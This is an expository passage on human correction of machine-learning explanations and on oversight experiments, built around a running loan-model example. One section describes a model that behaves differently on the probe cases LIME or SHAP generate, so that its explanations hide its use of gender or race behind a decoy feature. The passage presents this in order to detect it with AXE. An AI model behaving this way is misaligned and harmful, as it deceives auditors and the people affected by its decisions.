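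The corrections also depend on LIME, which is an explainer added after training. According to *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023), Teso pointed out that such explainers can produce fragile and unfaithful explanations. The officer might then correct a fault the model doesn't have or miss a real one. Early explanations are especially unreliable because the model has seen so few cases, and Teso and Kersting suggest hiding them for the first few rounds.

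### Penalising the wrong reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) adds the correction to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The paper describes a model for prioritising the care of pneumonia patients that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma patients had better recorded outcomes because they had received better care. A doctor would know this, but the model could not learn it from the training data alone.

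In their method, a person marks feature $d$ as irrelevant in case $n$ by setting $A_{nd}$ to 1. All the other entries in $A$ are 0. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{n,k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if case $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the model's probability for that class. The first term penalises wrong answers, and the last is a standard penalty on large model parameters $\theta_i$. The middle term penalises wrong reasons. Its derivative measures how quickly the log probabilities change when feature $x_{nd}$ changes slightly, so the penalty grows as the model becomes more sensitive to a marked feature. Ross and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ so that the first two terms were of similar size, which meant a value of 1,000 in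 most of their experiments.

The formula has a quirk that affects the loan example. With two classes, default and no default, and a default probability of $p$, the derivative inside the brackets is

$$\frac{1-2p}{p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}$$

In the bank's model, the estimate rises by one point for each point of the area's past default rate, so $\partial p/\partial x$ is 1. For an applicant at 20%, the derivative in the penalty is 0.6/0.16 = 3.75, and its square is about 14. For the example applicant, at exactly 50%, that derivative is zero. If the officer marked the postcode only on this applicant's file, the penalty would start at zero even though the postcode adds 15 points to the estimate, so she would need to mark it on many files.

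The penalty discourages the model from using a feature but doesn't forbid it. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deletion because people's markings may be imprecise and many features matter only in some cases. The penalty also doesn't specify whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction. In the pneumonia example, it would push the effect of asthma towards zero but would not teach the model that asthma raises the risk. Unlike counterexamples, it works only with models that have usable derivatives, such as neural networks.

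In one test, Ross and colleagues added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images was 99.6% accurate in training but 55% accurate in the test, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. The researchers report that penalising the network's sensitivity to the squares overcame the problem.

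### Where the postcode's influence can go

A model under this kind of penalty will learn other ways to reduce its errors. Ross and colleagues showed this with small coloured images that two rules could classify equally well. One rule was whether the four corners were the same colour, and the other was whether three pixels in the top row were all different colours. The network consistently learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised its use of the corners, it switched to the top row, and with weaker penalties it often used a mixture of the two.

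Getting the model to switch rules took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some.

The same thing can happen with the postcode. Suppose the bank also records the past default rate of each applicant's nearest branch, which the current model ignores. Among past applicants, each extra point on the branch's rate goes with an average of 0.8 extra points on the postcode's rate, and neither is related to the other three features. The bank refits the model by least squares, with a penalty strong enough to hold the postcode's weight at zero. The branch's new weight is its old weight plus 0.8 times the postcode's old weight:

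$$0+0.8\times 1=0.8$$

The applicant's branch has a default rate of 20%, compared with an average of 10%, so it now adds 8 points.

| Feature | Before | After penalising postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | +15 | 0 |
| Nearest branch | 0 | +8 |
| Missed payments | +10 | +10 |
| Debt ratio | +8 | +8 |
| Income | −3 | −3 |
| Estimate | 50% | 43% |

More than half of the postcode's effect remains, now through the branch. Whether this is a problem depends on why the officer objected to the postcode. If she was worried that it correlates with race, she should object to the branch as well, since it probably does too. The branch may be a good replacement if she objected because the bank's postcode records are full of mistakes.

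If nothing else in the data could stand in for the postcode, all 15 points would disappear and the estimate would fall to 35%. The model would also become less accurate if postcodes help to predict default. On the coloured images, a network penalised for using either rule did no better than guessing.

### Switching off learned features with FIND

Correcting single predictions can miss problems that affect a whole model. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) therefore asked people to judge what text classifiers had learned. Each classifier was a small neural network with 30 learned features, internal detectors that respond to short phrases. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it and asked ten crowd workers which class the cloud suggested.

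In their first experiment, the researchers scored each answer about a learned feature from −2 to 2, with higher scores for answers that matched the way the classifier used that feature. They averaged the scores for each feature and sorted the 30 features into three groups of ten. Disabling the top ten damaged the classifier much more than disabling the bottom ten. Without the bottom ten, the classifier became slightly better at judging restaurant reviews but slightly worse at sorting product reviews into categories. The workers could therefore tell roughly which features mattered, though even the lowest-ranked ones could be useful.

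FIND disables a feature by setting its connections to the output to zero and then retraining only the final layer. Two further experiments disabled a feature whenever most workers disagreed with the classifier about which class the feature supported. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall, and higher is better.

| Task | Features disabled, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telling surgeons from nurses in biographies | 11.3 of 30 | Gender gap in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149 |
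| Detecting abusive language | 12 of 30 | Gender bias rose |
| Telling Christian from atheist newsgroup posts | 14.3 of 30 | F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 |
| The same classifiers on web pages about religion | 14.3 of 30 | F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 |

The last two rows show why a small loss of accuracy on familiar data can be worth accepting. The classifiers had learned to recognise atheist posts partly from people's names, such as Keith and Gregg, which did not help them classify web pages.

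The abusive-language result shows that sensible-looking corrections can have drawbacks. Many of the learned features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, so the workers judged them relevant and kept them. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced almost every measure of bias, but the F1 score on the original data fell by 4%. A learned feature in a loan model could similarly combine postcodes with missed payments, and the officer couldn't remove one without the other.

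FIND worked less well on another type of network, whose learned features were harder to show as word clouds. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also noted that BERT-base, then a widely used language model, had 768 features before its final layer, which would take a lot of human effort to check. Ameisen and colleagues later labelled internal features in a similar way, but to map a model rather than repair it.

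### Editing rules with CoExplain

An officer may find it easier to write down how she would decide than to mark features on hundreds of files. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, describe CoExplain, which lets people edit a model's rules and passes the edits on to a neural network. It has three modes:

- To let people read the network, it trains a decision tree to imitate the network's predictions.
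- To let people write, it converts their edited tree into an equivalent network. Each test in the tree, such as "age at least 40", becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no".
- To enhance the rules, it retrains the network on data and displays the result as a new tree. It can adjust only the thresholds or rearrange the whole tree, and people can set how closely the new version must follow theirs.

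CoExplain lets users edit rules, not attribution scores. The loan officer could write "if there are two or more missed payments, predict default", but she couldn't reduce the postcode's score from +15 to +3. The bars in Nakao and colleagues' loan interface came closer to allowing that kind of change.

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people from a university, who worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the rules, another could edit them by hand, and the third used CoExplain. To create a mismatch, the researchers trained the model on one part of the data and gave participants guideline rules that fitted a different part.

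| Group | People | Accuracy on the model's original data | Accuracy on the guideline data | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 15 | 78.9% | 49.5% | None |
| Editing by hand | 14 | 59.8% | 71.4% | 7.18 minutes |
| CoExplain | 14 | 69.9% | 75.7% | 3.36 minutes |

The reported editing time was 3.36 minutes for people using CoExplain and 7.18 minutes for a separate group who edited by hand. The CoExplain group also made fewer edits, 9 on average compared with 14, and accepted about 90% of the changes CoExplain suggested.

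Editing made the models fit the guideline data better and their original data worse. The interface's overall effect on guideline accuracy was not statistically significant, although the group averages differed widely. Editing is worthwhile only if the guideline describes the cases the model will be used on. A loan officer with outdated beliefs about who defaults could make a model worse by editing it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may contribute biased or mistaken rules.

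People who could edit the rules were also better at predicting the model's output. On the heart disease task, with the rules in view, they were right about 93% of the time, compared with 74% for those who could only read them. Some of this advantage probably comes from having written the rules. The advantage may be small for a model that someone else has edited, or for a large model, since the trees tested had at most four levels.

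Chen and colleagues compared CoExplain with the more common method of labelling examples. In a simulation on the heart disease data, matching the accuracy that people had reached with CoExplain took 148 labelled cases, which they estimated a person would need about 16 minutes to label. This favours rule editing when the person knows the rules, but a doctor who recognises a risky patient but can't say why might do better with labels.

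### Choosing another model

The bank may not need to correct its model if an equally good one already relies on the right features. A Rashomon set contains all the models that perform almost as well as the best one. With $L(f)$ as the error of model $f$, $L^*$ as the lowest error and $\epsilon$ as the extra error the bank will accept, the set is

$$R_\epsilon=\{f: L(f)\le L^*+\epsilon\}$$

Finding every such model is impractical for neural networks, but the bank can collect some by training the same network many times. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks in batches of 100, varying only random factors such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. Networks with similar accuracy could predict the same class for a case even though their attribution scores pointed to different features.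 On tabular data, varying the starting weights usually produced the least overlap in the networks' top features. Apicella and colleagues caution that such differences do not prove that the networks work differently inside.

Suppose the bank finds two other models that are as accurate as its current one across all its old applications. The officer ranked missed payments first, followed by debt ratio, income and postcode.

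| Feature | Current model | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +10 | +14 | +12 |
| Debt ratio | +8 | +10 | +9 |
| Income | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| Postcode | +15 | +2 | +1 |
| Nearest branch | 0 | 0 | +12 |
| Estimate | 50% | 42% | 50% |

Both alternatives put her four features in the right order, but Model C still relies on the applicant's location through a feature she never ranked. Choosing Model B lowers this applicant's estimate by 8 points, even though the two models are equally accurate overall. The bank therefore can't treat the choice as a matter of presentation. It could just as easily pick a model because its explanations suit the bank.

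Matching a ranking is also a weak test of what a model does. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that measures based on agreement with a fixed ranking can hide differences between similar models. In its example, one model gives two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. The order is the same, so the measures give both models the same score. A loan model with scores of +10, +9, −8 and +7 would match the officer's ranking perfectly, even though the postcode would still add 7 points.

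Some models can also cause explanations to be misleading. Rawal and colleagues recreated an attack in which a model uses a protected feature, such as gender or race, on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generates. The explanation then shows a harmless decoy feature instead. If the bank relied on such explanations to avoid a model that uses protected features, it could still choose one that does.

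Their test for this, AXE, uses only real cases. It takes the features an explanation ranks as most important, finds the cases most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for them predict its output for the case in question. In one test on German credit data, the model favoured men. Explanations that named gender scored 1.000 and those that named the decoy 0.680. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten tests, while two measures that work by altering the inputs were wrong half the time.

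AXE seems less suited to detecting influence that has moved to a correlated feature. It measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, and a close substitute predicts it too. If postcode and branch rates nearly always vary together, an explanation that names either one will get a similar score, whichever the model uses. To separate them, the bank has to change one while holding the other fixed, which produces the kind of artificial case that the attack exploits. Both kinds of test are therefore worth using.

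### Checking that the model really changed

The bank should run the old and new models on the same applications, with the same attribution settings, and compare their raw scores. A lower score for the postcode is necessary but not enough, because the postcode's effect can move to another feature. In the retrained model with the branch feature, 8 percentage points moved to the branch. Changing only the applicant's postcode to the average no longer affects the estimate, so the correction appears to have worked, but changing both the postcode and the branch to their averages lowers the estimate from 43% to 35%.

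This test requires the bank to know which features might replace the postcode. The bank can find candidates by training a small model to predict the postcode's default rate from the other columns and checking which help most. It can also compare applicants with similar payment records, debts and incomes who live in different areas. The old model would put the example applicant 15 points above a similar person from an average area with an average branch, and the new one still puts her 8 points above. This comparison reveals the gap even if nobody has thought of the branch as a possible replacement.

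Chance can also make a correction look effective. Retrained networks can differ even when only the random starting point has changed, so the bank should retrain several times with the officer's correction and several times without it. If the postcode's score varies between +6 and +15 without any correction, a fall to +9 after a single corrected run is weak evidence that the correction worked.

Accuracy needs checking on new data as well as old. A model that has stopped relying on a misleading pattern may do slightly worse on familiar cases and better where the pattern no longer holds, as FIND's classifiers did on the religious web pages. The bank could test its model on applications from a later year or from a region not in the training data.

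It should also look at files the officer never marked. Counterexamples and penalties act directly only on the cases someone has corrected, so the postcode's score could fall almost to zero on the corrected files and stay near +15 on the rest.

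## What experiments show about oversight

Rerunning old applications can show whether the bank's model has changed, but finding out whether the loan officer catches more of its mistakes requires an experiment in which people work with a model that is sometimes wrong. Lai and colleagues ran two such experiments, comparing raw attribution scores with versions adjusted by human input. They used film reviews instead of loan files because anyone fluent in English can judge whether a review is favourable.

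### A film-review task with a fallible model

Lai and colleagues trained a version of the language model BERT on 200 reviews. It classified 85.2% of test reviews correctly, while the best models of the time reached almost 95%. They kept the training set small so that the model would make errors for participants to catch.

For each review, participants saw the model's verdict and highlights on the ten words with the highest LIME scores. Blue words counted towards a positive verdict and red words towards a negative one, and darker shades marked higher scores.

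The tool decides which highlighted words to grey out with the logistic regression it trained on people's answers to ten practice reviews. For each word, it calculates

$$P(\text{relevant})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot v+b)}}$$

Here $v$ is the list of 100 numbers that represents the word, and the tool learns $w$ and $b$ from about 100 answers per person. Words with similar meanings have similar lists, so picking "masterpiece" also makes the tool more likely to count related words as relevant. A word's list is the same in every sentence, so the tool treats "like" the same way in "I like this film" and "it felt like hours".

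Participants then judged 20 new reviews. The model was wrong about half of them, much more often than on ordinary reviews. All participants were paid online workers in the US. No group worked without the AI, so the experiments can't show whether either kind of highlight was better than no help.

### When people gave their own input

The first experiment divided 118 people into three groups of about 40. One group saw raw highlights. The other two saw highlights adjusted to their own input, which was open-ended for one group and critique-based for the other.

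Adjusting the highlights made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.09) or over-reliance (p = 0.06). Both results were close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the open-ended group had the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance.

Both groups that gave input found the AI more helpful than the control group did, and were more comfortable with the idea of using it to choose films. They also felt they understood the model better, although this result was borderline for the open-ended group. But they found the work more mentally demanding, probably because they had to provide the input.

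The open-ended group gave the tool less to learn from. Its members named an average of 11.1 different words each, while those in the critique group endorsed 51.9. This is partly because critiquing took less effort. Critique participants could simply agree with up to 100 highlighted words, while the others had to find words and write them down.

The open-ended answers were also one-sided. Their ten most common words were all positive, such as "amazing", so they gave the tool little information about what makes a review negative. The model misjudged one positive review as negative. An open-ended participant's version of the explanation still highlighted "this" and "to" as negative words, while a critique participant's version greyed them out. The open-ended group was more likely to follow the model's mistake on this review. But the critique group's input had flaws too, since the words the tool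 most often greyed out for them included "not" and "bad".

### When a panel gave the input

The second experiment had 161 participants, none of whom gave input. The adjusted highlights followed the majority vote of the first experiment's critique group. Two groups judged randomly chosen reviews, one with raw highlights and one with adjusted highlights. Two more groups did the same with the 20 reviews from the first experiment.

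On the random reviews, the adjusted highlights helped:

| Measure | Raw highlights | Adjusted highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the model | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong (over-reliance) | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Agreement when the model was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The last row follows from the two above it, because the model was right on half the reviews. People rejected more of the model's wrong answers and still accepted nearly all of its right ones, as an overseer should, so they had not simply become more suspicious of it.

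The gain in accuracy would probably be smaller in ordinary use. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 85.2% of the time, their accuracy would rise from 88.0% to 91.2%, about 3 points instead of 7. They might also check less carefully if they rarely saw errors.

On the fixed set of 20 reviews, there was again no significant improvement, and the trend was slightly negative.

### Why both results matter

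The random reviews give a better estimate of the average effect. In the first experiment, participants' mistakes were concentrated in two of the 20 reviews. Adjusted highlights reduced mistakes on those two but increased them on others. Since everyone saw the same reviews, recruiting more people would only have made the estimate for those 20 more precise. The random reviews came from a test set of 500, so any one review's peculiarities had less influence on the result.

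Still, the second experiment also found no gain on the fixed set, with new participants and panel input, so the first result shouldn't be put down to chance. A tool that helps on average may not help with a particular batch of cases. A loan officer who handles one branch's applications also sees a narrow sample, so her bank would need to test the tool on applications like those.

The positive result also needs caution, because it comes from one comparison of about 80 people. Lai and colleagues analysed the random and fixed reviews separately, and a significant result in one but not the other doesn't prove that the effects differed. They also didn't test people's own input on random reviews, so the evidence that greying out features reduces over-reliance comes only from panel input. If the officer chooses which features to grey out, the closest evidence is the first experiment, which found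 no benefit to participants' decisions.

### How contrast could expose an error

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a theory of how explanations help people catch errors. They distinguish the correct answer for a case, $f(x)$, from the model's answer, $g(x)$. The model is wrong when the two differ:

$$z(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)\neq g(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

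Attribution scores come from $g$ alone. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove, within their framework, that such scores can improve a person's understanding of the model but can't help her recognise its errors unless she has some knowledge of the task. The loan officer can see from the postcode's +15 why the estimate is 50%. She needs to know something about postcodes and repayment that conflicts with the model's reasoning to suspect that 50% is too high.

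In experiments by Chen, Feng and colleagues, participants agreed with the AI more often when the task gave them no chance to use their own intuitions, and when the explanation matched those intuitions. The researchers describe these results as supporting evidence, not a direct test of their theorems. The second result also suggests that an explanation adjusted to fit the officer's beliefs might lead her to agree with the model even when it is wrong.

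Lai and colleagues suggest that greyed-out words provide this kind of contrast, because they show the reader where the model used a word that people would not. They also measured the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer. Greying out raised this share from 35.9% to 43.5% for random reviews that the model got wrong, and from 77.7% to 79.2% for reviews it got right.

The loan example shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose the applicant would repay, so the estimate should be lower. In the raw scores, 33 points raise the estimate and 3 lower it, so 3 of 36 points, or 8%, support the correct answer. Greying out the postcode raises this share to 3 of 21, or 14%. But if the applicant would default, the same change reduces the share supporting the correct answer from 92% to 86%. The officer benefits only if the features she rejects tend to be the ones that push the model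 towards the wrong answer.

The film-review figures fit the contrast theory but don't establish it. Readers may have noticed the greyed-out words and become suspicious, or they may have ignored them and followed whichever colour was more common among the rest. Even after the adjustment, most highlights on misjudged reviews still pointed to the wrong answer on average, so counting colours would often have misled people. The share pointing to the right answer also rose on the fixed set of reviews, but over-reliance did not fall there, so a better balance of highlights is not enough to reduce it.

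A further experiment could distinguish between these explanations. One group would see irrelevant words greyed out, and another would see those words without highlighting. Both groups would see the same balance of colours, but only the first would see which words the model had used for poor reasons. A third group would see random words greyed out, to test whether a less cluttered display was enough.

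### Noticing a bad reason and following it anyway

People can disagree with a model's reasons and still accept its answer. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while using an AI system. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and others guessed a person's profession from a biography. They judged 16 cases alone and then again with the AI, which was wrong about six. Nobody adjusted the explanations, which were LIME scores for half the cases and, for the other half, two similar past cases with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

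| Task | Accuracy alone | With LIME scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

In 31 instances with LIME scores, the AI was wrong and the person had been right on their own. The person gave up the right answer in 18 of them. With similar cases as the explanation, this happened in 14 of 38 such instances.

Ten of the 18 lost answers were about professions. In three of the ten, the participants said they had little idea of the answer, and in three more they found the explanation convincing. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway. One participant said the highlights led people to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading the text, which makes it more plausible that colour-counting explains Lai and colleagues'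 results.

Disagreement can also cause false alarms. In 95 instances with LIME scores, the AI and the person were both right at first, and in six of them the person switched to a wrong answer. They switched mainly because something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature, looked wrong to them. A loan officer could similarly reject a sound estimate because she thinks debt ratio should count for 5 points instead of 8.

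The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning, so the percentages are only a rough guide. But the advantage of similar cases fits the theory of contrast. A past case with a known outcome gives people evidence about the correct answer, which attribution scores cannot provide. The bank could show the officer two similar past applicants and whether they repaid.

Contrast in an explanation doesn't help people who barely look at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had people predict which university students would drop out, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

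The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. But Spillner and colleagues estimate that people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with them, so mistakes that the officer and the model both make would get the least scrutiny.

When explanations are shown may matter too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's answer. Showing them only when a person's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. Showing them all the time helped less, possibly because people stopped examining them closely. Lai and colleagues' tool greyed out words in every review, and each participant judged only 20 reviews, so its benefit might fade for an officer who sees hundreds of files.

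### More confidence without better decisions

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied cases closer to the loan officer's work than film reviews are. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets, including real card transactions and two sets of credit data.

Participants saw a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four features that had the largest SHAP-style scores. Some cases had no explanation, as a control. Participants decided whether each case was risky and rated their confidence. The researchers compared eight variants of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in features that the calculation has not yet revealed.

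None of the eight variants reliably improved accuracy, but some increased confidence. The table gives odds ratios relative to no explanation, where 1 means no difference and ratios above 1 mean higher odds of a correct decision or of greater confidence.

| Way of filling in missing features | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Values likely given the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 |
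| Values that would change the model's decision | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Random values, each drawn independently | 1.19 | 1.20 |

The paper's abstract says that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", which is a little too strong. All eight estimates were above 1, but one was only 1.02, and the clearest increases came from the first three variants in the table. Participants rated the fourth variant clearest, yet its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant either. Most participants already knew about Shapley values, so inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the extra confidence.

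The audit's interface gave people no way to adjust explanations, so the audit can't show whether an officer's weights or deletions would help her. It does show that how confident people feel and how clear they find an explanation are poor measures of whether it improves their decisions. If the bank's officers say they feel surer after adjusting the scores, the bank still has to check whether they catch more mistakes.

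The audit is also consistent with the positive result on film reviews. The increase from 74.6% to 81.8% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5. The fourth variant's estimate of 1.19 is uncertain enough to be compatible with an effect of that size, no effect, or a small harm. The comparisons also differed, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared explanations with no explanation, while Lai and colleagues compared adjusted explanations with raw ones. Adjusted scores could therefore help even if raw scores are useless on average, but no experiment has shown this for loans.

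The trials of CoExplain and CafGa leave this gap open, because neither measured whether adjusted attribution scores help people catch errors.

### How control affects acceptance

Giving people control over an algorithm makes them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 180 people chose whether to rely on a model's predictions. Of those who could adjust the predictions within a limit, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. This replicated a 2018 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues. Showing people how the model worked made no statistically significant difference, with 63.9% choosing the transparent model and 60.2% the opaque one.

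Control also affects how people judge a system. In a collaborative game, participants in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) rated an AI partner as more predictable, effective and enjoyable when they could control its behaviour than when its settings were hidden. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews similar evidence from business forecasting, where letting people choose a model and its settings can increase satisfaction and reduce later changes to the forecasts. People often avoided the worst model, though they did not always choose the best one.

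Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern with explanations. People who gave their own input rated the AI as more useful, while people who saw highlights adjusted by a panel did not, even on the same 20 reviews. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to having control and to becoming familiar with the task while giving input. Their experiments can't separate these two causes because no group gave input and then saw raw highlights.

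Greater acceptance is useful when people would otherwise reject a model that is better than they are. It can be a problem for an overseer, because she also has to reject the model's mistakes. Fewer later changes to a forecast could mean that the forecast was better or that people checked it less, and the bank can't tell which from acceptance rates alone.

The kind of control also matters. In the algorithm-aversion experiment, people who adjusted a prediction changed the answer they would use. But when the loan officer greys out the postcode in the explanation, the model's estimate stays at 50%. If greying it out makes her more willing to accept that estimate, she is trusting the model more because of a correction that was never made.

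## How human input distorts explanations

The officer who greys out the postcode and then trusts the estimate more has at least seen the postcode. Other kinds of human input make a problem harder for her to notice. Distortion can come from the weights she supplies, from how she reads the result, or from someone else's choice of what to show her.

### Masking

Masking happens when a person's view of what *should* matter hides what the model relies on. For example, the officer objected to the model's use of the postcode. When the tool multiplied the raw scores by her weights, the postcode's score fell from +15 to +3.6, which removed most of the evidence that the model was using it.

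The error is largest where she and the model disagree most, which is where an overseer most needs accurate information. Masking always understates a feature's contribution, so averaging repeated explanations doesn't help as it would with the sampling noise in LIME, which overstates the postcode's contribution in some runs and understates it in others. The next officer sees +3.6 and has little reason to complain, and the bank may take her silence as a sign that it has fixed the problem.

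An explanation can also mask a reason when nobody adjusts the scores by hand. Jacovi and Goldberg examined text classifiers made of two parts, one that picks words to highlight and another that predicts from those words alone. The first part may already have determined the answer, as in their invented review that mentioned Iran, and can pass it on through its choice of words. The highlights still look faithful because the second part uses no other text. To test for hidden signals, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the classifiers' decisions from the positions of the highlighted words alone. They succeeded 69% of the time for one classifier of film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing, but did barely better than chance on some other tasks. They note that the design allows the second part to use the positions, but that these results don't prove it does.

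Masking is visible when a feature's score doesn't match its effect on the model's output, as when a postcode scores +3.6 but moves the estimate by 15 points.

### Projection

People also interpret explanations using assumptions they never enter into the tool. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people expect an AI system to decide as they would. On this account, people compare the system's explanation with the one they would have given, and revise that expectation if the two look different.

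The theory uses Bayes' rule, which updates a starting belief in light of evidence. For an image $x$, a possible label $c$ and a heatmap $e$ showing which parts of the image mattered, a person's belief that the AI chose $c$ is

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)},\qquad p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\exp\bigl(-\lambda(1-s_c)\bigr)$$

$P(c\mid x)$ is the belief before seeing the heatmap. $s_c$ measures how similar the heatmap is to the regions people would mark to justify label $c$, and it equals 1 for a perfect match. A larger $\lambda$ gives a mismatch more weight.

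For one of the experiment's images, people had to say whether the AI had chosen "toaster" or "quill". Suppose they start out 73% sure of "toaster", and $\lambda$ is 3. If the heatmap has a similarity of 0.2 to the regions they would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to those they would mark for a quill, it multiplies the odds of "quill" by $\exp(3\times 0.6)$, or about 6, and raises their belief in "quill" from 27% to 69%.

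Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. For each image, participants chose between the true label and one other label. When the AI was wrong, the other label was the AI's answer. One group of 41 people saw only the images, and another group of 46 also saw heatmaps. Separate groups provided the comparison maps by drawing the regions they thought were important for each label.

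Without heatmaps, people predicted that the AI would choose the true label 73% of the time, but it did so for 34% of the images. Heatmaps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points where the AI was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points where it was right. For 33 of the 89 images, the heatmap made predictions less accurate. The theory predicted much of this variation, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between its predictions and people's answers.

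Nobody adjusted the heatmaps, but the theory can be used to predict the effect of doing so. Suppose an adjustment moves the heatmap in the toaster example closer to what people expect, so the similarity is 0.7 for "toaster" and 0.5 for "quill". Belief in "quill" would then fall to 17%, lower than the 27% people started with. An explanation that fits the reader's expectations can therefore leave her worse informed about the model than no explanation would.

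The same could happen to the loan officer. She would ignore the postcode, so she assumes that the model does too, and an explanation that lists the postcode near the bottom supports that belief. A warning sign is that her guesses about the model's estimates always match her own judgment of the applicants, even when the model's actual estimates differ from it.

Yang and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's answer, and it is easier to improve those predictions than people's own judgment of the case. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images and found that the heatmaps did not reliably help people. They usually helped people understand the AI only where it was wrong, and usually helped people judge the image itself only where the AI was right. An officer deciding on an application is doing something closer to judging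 the image, a task in which heatmaps seldom helped people when the AI was wrong.

### Confirmation

People may also judge an explanation by how well it agrees with their own view. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) call this "explanation confirmation bias". They noticed it in themselves while preparing their study: they were pleased when the machine highlighted the words they would have picked and frustrated when it highlighted others.

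Pafla and colleagues asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages. For some answers, the participants highlighted the words that justified them, and for others they wrote an explanation. Then 136 new people judged whether answers to similar questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Some of the judges saw highlights made by people, and others saw highlights that one of two attribution methods, integrated gradients or conservative LRP, calculated from the language model BERT. The researchers told all 136 that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

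The human highlights had nothing to do with how BERT worked, since people had made them to justify their own answers. Participants still found them more helpful than either kind of machine highlight. The gap between human highlights and integrated gradients was 1.2 points on a five-point scale. But human highlights didn't make people better at judging the answers:

| What people saw with the answer | Correct judgments |
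|---|---|
| No highlights | 79.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Human highlights | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted in the text | 71.7% |

The table shows that a large gain in perceived helpfulness can come without any measurable gain in accuracy. It doesn't show that human highlights do harm, because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Across the study, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38), although this partly reflects the unusually high share of wrong answers. Participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers overall, counting the groups that saw written explanations or none.

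Pafla and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as an explanation, which fits these results, but they didn't test it directly. They never compared the highlights with those each participant would have chosen. Participants also liked highlights of just the answer about as much as the human highlights, so they may have liked both kinds because they made the answer easy to find.

People also tend to believe a prediction once it comes with an explanation. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), participants saw an image classifier's predictions together with heatmaps or matching image patches. Depending on the type of explanation and the images, they judged 66% to 76% of the correct predictions to be right, but also 54% to 67% of the wrong ones. In another task, they had to pick the correct prediction out of four, each with its own explanation. Using GradCAM heatmaps of birds, they succeeded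 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

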